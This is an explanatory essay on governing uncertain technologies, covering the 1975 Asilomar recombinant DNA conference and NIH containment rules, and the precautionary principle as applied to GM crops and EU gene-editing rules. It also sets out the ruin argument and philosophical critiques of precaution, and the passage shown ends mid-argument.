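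The alarm began with an experiment proposed at Stanford University, where the biochemist Paul Berg was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that his student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the experiment in the autumn of 1971.

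For the experiment to cause cancer, a bacterium would have to escape, survive in someone's gut, keep the viral DNA and deliver it in working form to human cells, which would then have to become cancerous. Biologists could doubt each step, but the threat was plausible because they had too little evidence to dismiss any of them.

Some evidence about SV40 was already reassuring. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that a meeting in January 1973 found no sign of a change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received the virus. But this evidence concerned the virus itself, and a gut bacterium carrying its genes might spread them in a new way.

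### The Berg letter

In June 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each carried resistance to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy asked Paul Berg to lead a committee.

The committee published its advice in July 1974 as a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

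- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

The committee advised researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. It also asked for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and for an international meeting early the next year.

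Berg and his co-signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might delay or prevent worthwhile experiments. They asked for the pause to last only until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop recombinant DNA molecules from spreading, and they did not claim that the mere possibility of harm justified a permanent ban.

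Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It was fairly easy to keep because few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the pause covered only some experiments for about seven months. Scientists' compliance is therefore weak evidence that they would obey a longer or broader ban.

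### What Asilomar decided

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted the work to resume without strict categories of restriction. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

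Researchers had learned little about the danger, but they were developing a better way to contain it. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, urged his colleagues to use bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. This "biological containment" complements physical barriers such as filters and airlocks, because the two tend to fail for different reasons. If a technician spills a culture, for example, the weakened bacteria should still die.

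On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about legal liability and told them to expect government regulation. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach their own agreement. The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and the next day only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against it.

The final version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, allowed most research to resume with safeguards that matched its estimated risk:

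| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Putting DNA from most cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Air pressure kept below that outside; weakened bacteria |
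| High | Adding genes that could make a microbe seriously harmful | Airlocks, showers and treated air and waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Scientists were still to put off the most dangerous experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They were also not to grow more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

Berg and colleagues acknowledged that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as evidence came in. They also listed what scientists most needed to find out, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab and whether carrying recombinant DNA would help or hinder them.

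### The NIH rules of June 1976

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. In June 1976, the NIH replaced them with detailed guidelines. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one for the most dangerous work. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 meant K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. In an EK2 system, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the added DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm the same level of safety.

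Researchers could trade physical containment for biological containment. Someone who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA, which might include a dormant virus, needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. Scientists who broke the rules risked losing their NIH grants, but compliance was voluntary for companies that took no federal money.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the first approved EK2 strain and named it χ1776 after the year of American independence. The strain could not build its cell wall without a chemical that is scarce in the gut, and bile killed it. Curtiss needed well over a year to make it, much longer than optimists at Asilomar had expected.

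### The polyoma tests

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, led the most direct test of the danger Pollack had feared. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. It infects mice so readily that even a tiny amount leaves antibodies in their blood, which makes mice sensitive detectors of the virus. If bacteria carrying the complete DNA of polyoma could not infect mice, it would be harder to believe that bacteria carrying fragments of other viruses would infect people.

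The team first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than virus particles were. Even so, injecting 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms was enough to infect a typical mouse. When the team fed mice micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, none became infected. Swallowing the DNA was therefore a poor route to infection even without a bacterium around it.

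In the main tests, also published in 1979, the researchers put the virus's complete DNA into plasmids inside weakened *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and found no signs of infection. They also put the viral DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Phages with one copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice. Injected phages with two copies joined end to end infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself. A mouse cell can cut a complete viral genome out of a double copy, but a single copy stays interrupted by the phage's DNA.

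This exception shows that the feared mechanism was possible, but it required an unusual arrangement of DNA and an injection. In every arrangement, the recombinant DNA was much less dangerous than the natural virus, which laboratories already handled with moderate precautions.

The tests covered only one virus and one species of bacterium, so they provided little evidence about toxin genes or about hosts that thrive outdoors. Even many negative results also cannot rule out a small risk. If each exposure had a 1% chance of causing infection, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 300 exposed mice became infected.

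The rules also slowed the tests meant to show whether the rules were necessary. Because the experiments involved an animal virus, the team needed a P4 laboratory and approved bacteria. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, wrote that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

### How the NIH relaxed the rules

Evidence against other steps on the feared path had begun to arrive before the polyoma results. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut infections judged that there was no serious risk of K-12 becoming an epidemic germ. Curtiss, who had called for stricter limits in 1974, told the NIH that his own work on weakening K-12 had changed his mind. Also in 1977, biologists discovered that stretches of non-coding DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches,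 so they were unlikely to make a working protein from a random piece of animal DNA.

The NIH made its first major revision to the rules in December 1978, when it lowered many containment levels and exempted some experiments. It then amended the rules about every three months. In January 1980, it moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest level of physical containment. By about 1982, local institutions handled most of the oversight that remained.

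The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, blames part of the delay on the 1976 rules, which had no clear procedure for timely revision. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he writes that proposals to relax the rules could look like violations of a fixed code. By early 1979 even Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that the NIH was moving too slowly.

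Along with the evidence, commercial interest in the technique created pressure to relax the rules. Some historians also see the later changes as part of the Reagan administration's wider deregulation, but the Falmouth meeting, the polyoma tests and the first major revision all came before that administration.

### The value of waiting

Two economics papers published in the same year as the Berg letter explain when a pause is worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land now or wait until people knew more about its value. Development could not be undone, so only waiting kept both choices open. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often. In both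 analyses, keeping a choice open has a value of its own, now usually called option value, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

Suppose that going ahead with a technology brings a benefit of 50 and carries a 10% chance of an irreversible loss of 200. On average, going ahead is worth

50 − 0.1 × 200 = 30.

Now suppose that a pause costs 5 and reveals for certain whether the danger is real. There is a 90% chance that the technology proves safe and people go ahead, gaining 50. Otherwise they abandon it and gain nothing. The pause is worth

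0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 = 40.

If the pause reveals nothing, people will face the same choice afterwards, and that choice will still be worth 30. They will have lost 5 by waiting, so the pause is worth only 25.

If a pause has only a probability q of revealing the truth, it is worth 25 + 15q, which exceeds 30 when q is greater than one third. A government that proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, how likely it is to succeed and which results would change its decision.

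The calculation is useful when nobody knows the odds of disaster. With a fully informative pause and the same losses and benefits, pausing is the best choice whenever the chance of disaster is between about 3% and 90%. Below that range, the danger is too small to justify the delay. Above it, the technology is so unlikely to prove safe that people should abandon it without pausing to find out. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should therefore both support the pause.

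Biologists could learn about recombinant DNA mainly by working with it, unlike Arrow and Fisher's landowner, who can learn by waiting. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the Asilomar statement, later asked how anyone could have found out the truth "without taking a minimum of risk".

Containment partly solved this problem by making mistakes easier to reverse. Suppose that, in the same example, researchers go ahead behind barriers that would limit the loss to 10 if the danger were real. They discover the truth as they work and stop if necessary. This is worth

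0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44,

which is better than the pause as long as the barriers cost less than 4. By this reasoning, the Asilomar scientists were right to replace the moratorium with containment, provided that the barriers worked. Brenner had warned before the meeting that accidents in this field would be "self-replicating", and weakening the bacteria made that less likely.

### Collingridge's dilemma

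A technology can become harder to control while people wait for evidence, a risk that the example leaves out. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people can change its course cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, people depend on it, and change is slow and expensive.

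Collingridge used the early motor car as an example. A British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century thought that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission could easily have influenced how the technology developed, but it had no way to foresee what cars would do to cities or the air.

His answer was to make decisions that people can correct. He advised favouring options that leave room for change, watching for signs of error, and limiting the damage from mistakes. The Asilomar statement came close to this advice five years before his book, since it treated every risk level as temporary and called for regular reassessment. The NIH guidelines were further from it because they lacked a clear procedure for revision.

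Recombinant DNA was unusually easy to control in 1974 because only a few laboratories did the work, and they depended on the same public funders. That was already changing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), a report on the conference's fiftieth-anniversary meeting, argues that people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, as scientists have recently done with mirror life. The meeting issued a statement on mirror life.

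Early control can be stricter than the danger warrants, however. In 1974 the biologists could stop the work easily, but they aimed their strictest rules at dangers that turned out to be small. An early restriction therefore needs to include a way to lift it.

### Judging Asilomar

Walters calls the caution prudent and estimates that it delayed research by at most two or three years. Recombinant DNA then spread through the world's laboratories without causing an epidemic. The experiments suggest that most of the work would have been safe without the rules, so the absence of an epidemic is not evidence that they prevented one. As Hansson's hypothetical retrospection requires, any defence of the caution has to rest on what the scientists could have known in 1975. They knew of a specific mechanism by which the research might cause a harm that could copy itself, and they had little data on the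 risk. The safeguards also let most of the research continue.

Critics who call the delay unnecessary have some support even by that standard. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and one working group's report included calculations on whether K-12 could become dangerous. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on the evidence and calculations. Two years later, scientists at the Falmouth meeting used similar reasoning to reach their reassuring conclusion. This suggests scientists could have relaxed the rules for K-12 sooner, though it does not show they should have ignored the other dangers. The delay probably did patients only modest harm. Diabetics, for example, already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

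Historians writing for the fiftieth anniversary focused more on who took part. Berg chose the guests himself, and most were senior scientists with an interest in continuing the work. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes Brenner's recollection that most people "just read and threw away" the letter. None of the group's members attended, and one said that a single left-wing guest among 150 scientists would have been a "set-up".

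The debate widened to the public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory there. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, where a protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" The city imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board let the research proceed under stricter rules than the NIH's. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that such local rules later helped biotechnology companies because investors knew what a city would allow. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of those firms anyway, but public involvement does not seem to have driven the industry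 away.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues more broadly that self-government protected scientists' autonomy at first but eventually "engendered reactive distrust". The scientists had interests that outsiders could reasonably question. Cobb reports that Berg was horrified to learn of Stanford's patent a few weeks before the conference. Cobb thinks the attempt at self-regulation would have looked self-serving if the news had come out. Yi adds that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the race to copy the insulin gene. But outside control was a real possibility throughout. Congress considered several bills and was too divided to pass any, but the threat of legislation gave scientists a reason to take their own rules seriously.

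The organisers also excluded biological warfare from the discussion. David Baltimore announced this when he opened the conference, although he said recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for it. One working group wanted to call for a treaty against engineered weapons, but the organisers left this out of the statement. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make such weapons, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A debate would probably not have stopped a government that went on to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. But the conference's safeguards were designed for accidents, and weakened bacteria offer no protection against someone who wants to spread a strong strain.

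## Genetically modified crops and the precautionary principle

The scientists at Asilomar wanted to keep modified organisms inside the laboratory, but crops have to grow outdoors. In 1996, American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale. Most of these crops carry a gene from another species that lets the plant survive a weedkiller or makes it produce a protein that kills insects. Pollen and seeds can spread the new genes beyond the field, and millions of people eat the harvest.

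American regulators decided that genetically modified crops posed no new kind of risk and approved them quickly. European governments cited the precautionary principle, and thirty years later farmers in the European Union still grow almost none of them.

### Three versions of the principle

Andy Stirling's *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016) traces the precautionary principle to environmental agreements of the 1970s and West German policy in the 1980s. The version that most countries have accepted comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures to protect the environment. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read quotes an almost identical declaration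 made at Bergen in 1990, which does not require the measures to be cost-effective.

In January 1998, scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The European Commission published its own version in February 2000, with conditions meant to stop governments from using the principle as an excuse to block trade.

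| Version | Threat | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full certainty, with no minimum stated | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not yet established | Take precautionary measures; the activity's proponents bear the burden of proof |
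| European Commission, 2000 | Harm greater than the level of protection the EU has chosen allows | A scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern | Take proportionate measures, weigh their costs and benefits, and review them as evidence comes in |

A case from 1999 shows how much the versions differ. John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that monarch butterfly caterpillars grew slowly and often died after eating leaves dusted with pollen from insect-resistant maize. Nobody knew how much pollen caterpillars ate in the wild. Under the Rio version, a government could not have cited this uncertainty as a reason to refuse a cheap safeguard, such as a strip of ordinary maize around each field, though it could have refused for other reasons. The Wingspread version would have required some precaution and made the seed companies responsible for proving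 that the maize was safe. Under the Commission's version, a government could have suspended planting while researchers investigated, but it would also have had to consider the insecticides that farmers would spray instead, which also kill butterflies.

Two years later, a group of field studies found that the most widely planted types posed a negligible risk to monarchs. One less common type had much more toxic pollen, and it was already leaving the market.

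### European policy from 1998 to 2026

The EU approved several GM crops in the 1990s, but approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No law required this halt, which lasted until May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) suggests that a series of food crises in the 1990s may have contributed to Europe's caution. In the worst, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe before scientists linked "mad cow disease" to a fatal brain disease in humans.

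The stricter rules began with Directive 2001/18. It required a separate environmental risk assessment for each GM organism, limited each approval to ten years and made companies monitor the product after it went on sale. It exempted plants bred by older methods, such as exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because these methods had a long safety record.

In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's halt on approving GM crops. In 2006, a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" in handling applications, and that several national bans were not based on a proper risk assessment. The EU lost largely because it had left applications unanswered. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law. The halt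 would also have been hard to defend under the European Commission's own version of the principle, which calls for measures based on a scientific evaluation.

In 2015, the EU let member states ban cultivation of GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, is grown commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain.

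By then, biologists could edit a plant's genes without adding DNA from another species. CRISPR, the best-known tool, cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell can introduce a mutation when it repairs the cut. In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Directive 2001/18 covered organisms made by such newer techniques. A plant with a mutation made by CRISPR therefore needed full authorisation, even though a plant with the same mutation caused by radiation was exempt. Laboratories cannot tell two such plants apart, which made the rule almost impossible to enforce. This also blocked applications, because companies had to supply a test that would identify their product.

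The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June, replaces this approach for plants that contain no DNA from species they could not cross with. It divides them into two categories:

- **Category 1** plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has confirmed this, they are exempt from the rules on GM organisms.
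- **Category 2** plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling. Member states may ban their cultivation.

According to Verfassungsblog, breeders of category 1 plants may insert or substitute up to 20 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) at a site, with no more than three such changes in a gene that encodes a protein. They may also delete stretches of any length. These limits are based on how closely a plant resembles what nature produces, which is only a rough guide to danger. A change to a single letter causes sickle-cell disease in humans, while some much larger changes have no effect. The regulation partly allows for this by excluding two traits from category 1 whatever the size of the change: herbicide tolerance, which can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and production of a known insecticide, which can harm pollinators.

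Category 1 labels will appear on seed but not on products in shops. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) adds that organic farmers may not use either category, and that emergency powers will still apply if a category 1 plant seems likely to pose a serious risk. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no equivalent route for farm animals or microorganisms. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, so the old rules continue until then.

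The regulation calls for a "precautionary and science-based approach", but its opponents say it violates the precautionary principle. When the Council of the European Union voted in April 2026, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia opposed it, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. In September, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced that his country would sue. According to TASR's *PM Fico*, he said that no evidence supported the EU's assurances of safety and that "we don't know what it could do to people". GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia's case is now before the Court of Justice and that a group including German organic breeders has brought another to the EU's General Court.

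SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia, relies on the 2018 ruling. But that ruling interpreted the old directive, and legislators can normally change what a directive covers. Slovakia's agriculture ministry had earlier argued that category 1 violates the precautionary principle in the EU's founding treaty, TASR reported. That argument is harder to dismiss because legislators cannot override the treaty. To rule on it, the court would have to decide how much evidence of safety the treaty requires.

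### Evidence about harm and the cost of delay

The largest reviews have found no sign that GM food is more dangerous than other food. In 2010, the European Commission summarised 130 projects it had funded over 25 years, involving more than 500 independent research groups, and concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than the products of conventional breeding. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, examined about 900 studies. It also compared rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with rates in western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no differences that suggested GM food was harmful.

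Comparisons of whole populations could detect a large increase in a common disease but might miss a small or very slow effect. They are therefore good evidence against a health catastrophe and weaker evidence against minor harm.

The committee also found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental damage, but it called the spread of glyphosate-resistant weeds a major problem for farmers. Glyphosate is the main weedkiller used with these crops, and weeds evolved resistance because so many farmers relied on it alone. A conventionally bred crop that tolerates glyphosate could cause the same problem, which supports the EU's decision to exclude the trait from category 1.

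*Statement*, from ENSSER, a network of critical scientists, rejects the safety case for gene editing and says that editing damages DNA and is less precise than its supporters claim. Editing can cause unintended mutations, but radiation causes far more, and the EU exempts plants bred with radiation from full assessment. If unintended mutations alone justified a full assessment, those plants would need one too. A 2013 European Environment Agency report, which The Nature Institute quotes, compared GM crops to asbestos and warned of a "late lessons case in the making". Asbestos had made many factory workers visibly ill decades before governments banned it, but nobody has found a comparable group of victims after thirty years of GM crops.

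Supporters of GM crops argue that delay has also done harm. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries than in rich ones, so these averages probably overstate what Europe lost. A post on Verfassungsblog accuses the EU of ignoring forgone benefits, such as those of blight-resistant potatoes and scab-resistant apples, which need much less fungicide.

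The most serious claim concerns golden rice, which contains beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a ten-year delay in introducing the rice. Their estimate assumes that the rice would otherwise have been ready and that people would have eaten it. But the first version contained little beta-carotene, and breeders struggled to match the yields of existing varieties, so regulation caused only part of the delay. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, but a court there withdrew the permit in 2024.

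### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that weighing benefits against harms is a mistake when the harm could be ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible. Their version of the precautionary principle applies only to ruin that could spread through a whole system, such as human extinction. In such cases, they say, whoever proposes an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

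They begin with repetition. A gambler who loses a small bet can play again, but one who loses everything has to stop. If an action carries a chance p of ruin each year, and the years are independent, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of ruin each year is 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. People who accept the risk every year because it is small will almost certainly be ruined in the end. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

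How long survival is likely to last depends on p, the yearly risk. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 6,900 years. At 1 in a billion, this takes about 690 million years. The argument also assumes that the yearly risk stays roughly constant. If it started at 1 in 10,000 and people learned enough to halve it every century, the risk would be about 1% in the first century and 0.5% in the second, and the total would never exceed about 2%. Planting the same maize for another year also adds less risk than introducing a new trait, because whether a particular maize plant can cause a catastrophe is mostly fixed by its biology, just as whether a bomb can ignite the air is fixed by physics.

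The second step is to treat ruin as an infinite loss, because it destroys the whole future. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But if there is any chance that a GM crop would one day prevent a famine that ends civilisation, banning it also has an infinite expected loss, and the calculation no longer favours either choice.

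The argument doesn't need infinity to be powerful. With eight billion people alive, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of killing everyone has an expected loss of

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 deaths a year,

which is more than malaria causes. A technology with that risk would need extraordinary benefits to be worth using, even if we ignored future generations.

Taleb and colleagues add that doubt about scientific models should make people more cautious about ruin. If a model is wrong, the outcome could be much better or much worse than predicted, and a better outcome cannot compensate for extinction.

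### Whether modified crops could cause ruin

Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary principle to GM crops but not to small-scale nuclear power, where an accident would do limited damage and scientists have studied the risks closely. They include GM crops for three main reasons: the crops and their genes can spread across the world, nobody can recall a gene that has entered wild plants, and engineers introduce changes that natural selection has not tested. They also think the danger has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are much less rare than experience suggests.

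Exposure to GM crops is wide. In 2014, GM varieties made up almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans. But wide exposure to a product is different from a harm that spreads by itself. If a protein in maize turned out to be toxic, people could stop eating it and farmers could plant other seed the next year. A slow poison might injure many people before anyone noticed, which would be a disaster but not ruin.

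A modified gene is harder to remove from wild plants than from crops. It tends to spread through a wild population only if it helps the plants survive or reproduce. Tolerance of a weedkiller does not help where nobody sprays, but resistance to insects might. Insect resistance could produce a tougher weed or harm the insects that feed on it. This damage could be permanent, but Taleb and colleagues do not explain how it would make agriculture collapse or end humanity.

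The most convincing way GM crops could cause a disaster is by making agriculture more uniform. If most farmers plant nearly identical crops, one disease can destroy much of the harvest, as in the Irish potato famine. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the plants shared a trait that made them vulnerable. Conventional breeders had introduced that trait, and farmers recovered by changing seed. Uniformity is therefore a danger with or without genetic modification, and a rule against uniform planting would address it more directly than a rule against GM crops.

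The distinction between engineering and selection is also less clear than they suggest. They contrast traditional breeding, in which bad variants die out locally, with moving a gene from a fish into a tomato. But breeders who irradiate seeds also create untested mutations, and seed companies can sell a successful conventional variety to farmers across a continent within a few years. Many category 1 plants have changes that could occur in any field. Their argument is stronger for genes from unrelated species, and stronger still for organisms designed to spread through wild populations.

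Taleb and colleagues reply to such points by comparing biologists to carpenters, whose knowledge of wood does not help calculate the odds at roulette. But a mathematician has to know how many pockets the wheel has before calculating those odds, and similarly needs biologists to determine whether a crop could lead to ruin at all.

They are right that a clean record proves little, as with the collider. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 a year, there would still be a 99.7% chance of getting through thirty years without one. The better evidence is that researchers have looked for early signs of the feared harms, such as toxic effects and invasive hybrids, and have found limited problems. GM crops therefore seem to fall outside the risks the ruin argument was designed for, unless someone describes how those problems could become global.

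### Whether the principle forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A government that applies the Wingspread version must act against GM rice because the rice might harm people. But a ban might also cause harm by leaving children without vitamin A, and its supporters cannot prove it safe. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they pay more attention to new dangers than to familiar ones, and wrongly assume that nature is benign.

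Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. If only one option could end civilisation, their principle forbids only that option. They compare using GM crops to fight hunger to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they point out that vitamin supplements in ordinary food could serve the same purpose as golden rice. This answer works only if the option they reject carries a risk of ruin.

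Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, limits the principle in a different way. He would apply the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only when four conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and all the outcomes considered are realistic. A rich European country with plenty of food may have little to gain from a new maize, but a country where children are going blind has much more to gain from golden rice, so the second condition fails there and the principle does not apply.

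In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel (2015) adds a consistency requirement: a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it would also forbid. Suppose a government bans a GM maize because it could cause serious harm by a plausible mechanism. If the ban would lead farmers to use more insecticide, which could seriously harm farm workers by an equally plausible mechanism, that version of the principle cannot support the ban. The government must require stronger evidence or choose a milder measure, such as monitoring. If several measures meet the consistency requirement, Steel prefers the one that costs least.

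Some critics call the precautionary principle the "Paralyzing Principle." Read replies that precaution has to consider dangers as a whole. Someone who stays at home forever to avoid traffic is not really being cautious, because they will suffer from lack of exercise. He also requires a real possibility of harm, not just a logical one, and argues that some things are so basic to all inquiry that it makes no sense to doubt them. These arguments help rule out absurd threats, but they are less helpful with GM crops, where people disagree about which possibilities are real.

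Stirling says that precaution applies equally to every option, including inaction, and that its purpose is to steer innovation rather than stop it. A government worried about potato blight, for example, would compare GM potatoes with conventional breeding, different farming methods and continued spraying. Critics complain that words such as "serious" and "irreversible" are vague. Stirling answers that the principle, like "proportionality" in law, was never meant to decide cases by itself. He adds that conventional risk assessment also depends on value judgements, such as how to weigh different kinds of harm, but often hides them.

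These replies answer Sunstein's objection by making the principle less demanding than the Wingspread version. Applying the principle then depends largely on judgements about evidence and alternatives, on which supporters and opponents of GM crops already disagree.

### Peterson's proof and Stewart's extension

Martin Peterson's *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) makes a more formal objection. It translates the principle into rules for choosing between actions and proves that these rules contradict others that most people accept. Rush Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) restates two of the proofs with weaker assumptions.

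The first proof starts from two premises:

- **Precaution.** If one action is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, reject it. If both are equally likely to, either is acceptable.
- **Covariance.** Other things being equal, an action is better if it makes a worse outcome less likely.

Suppose that two actions each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 1.5% chance of killing a billion people and a 0.5% chance of killing a million. The second has a 0.5% chance of killing a billion and a 1.5% chance of killing a million. The first premise implies that either action is acceptable, but the second premise implies that only the second action is, so the premises cannot both be true.

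Defenders can escape this proof easily by dropping the claim that equal chances of catastrophe make two actions equally acceptable. Stewart concedes that they might want to. The second proof uses a weaker form of precaution that leaves the claim out:

- **Weak precaution.** Reject an action if it is sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe, and neither chance is negligible.
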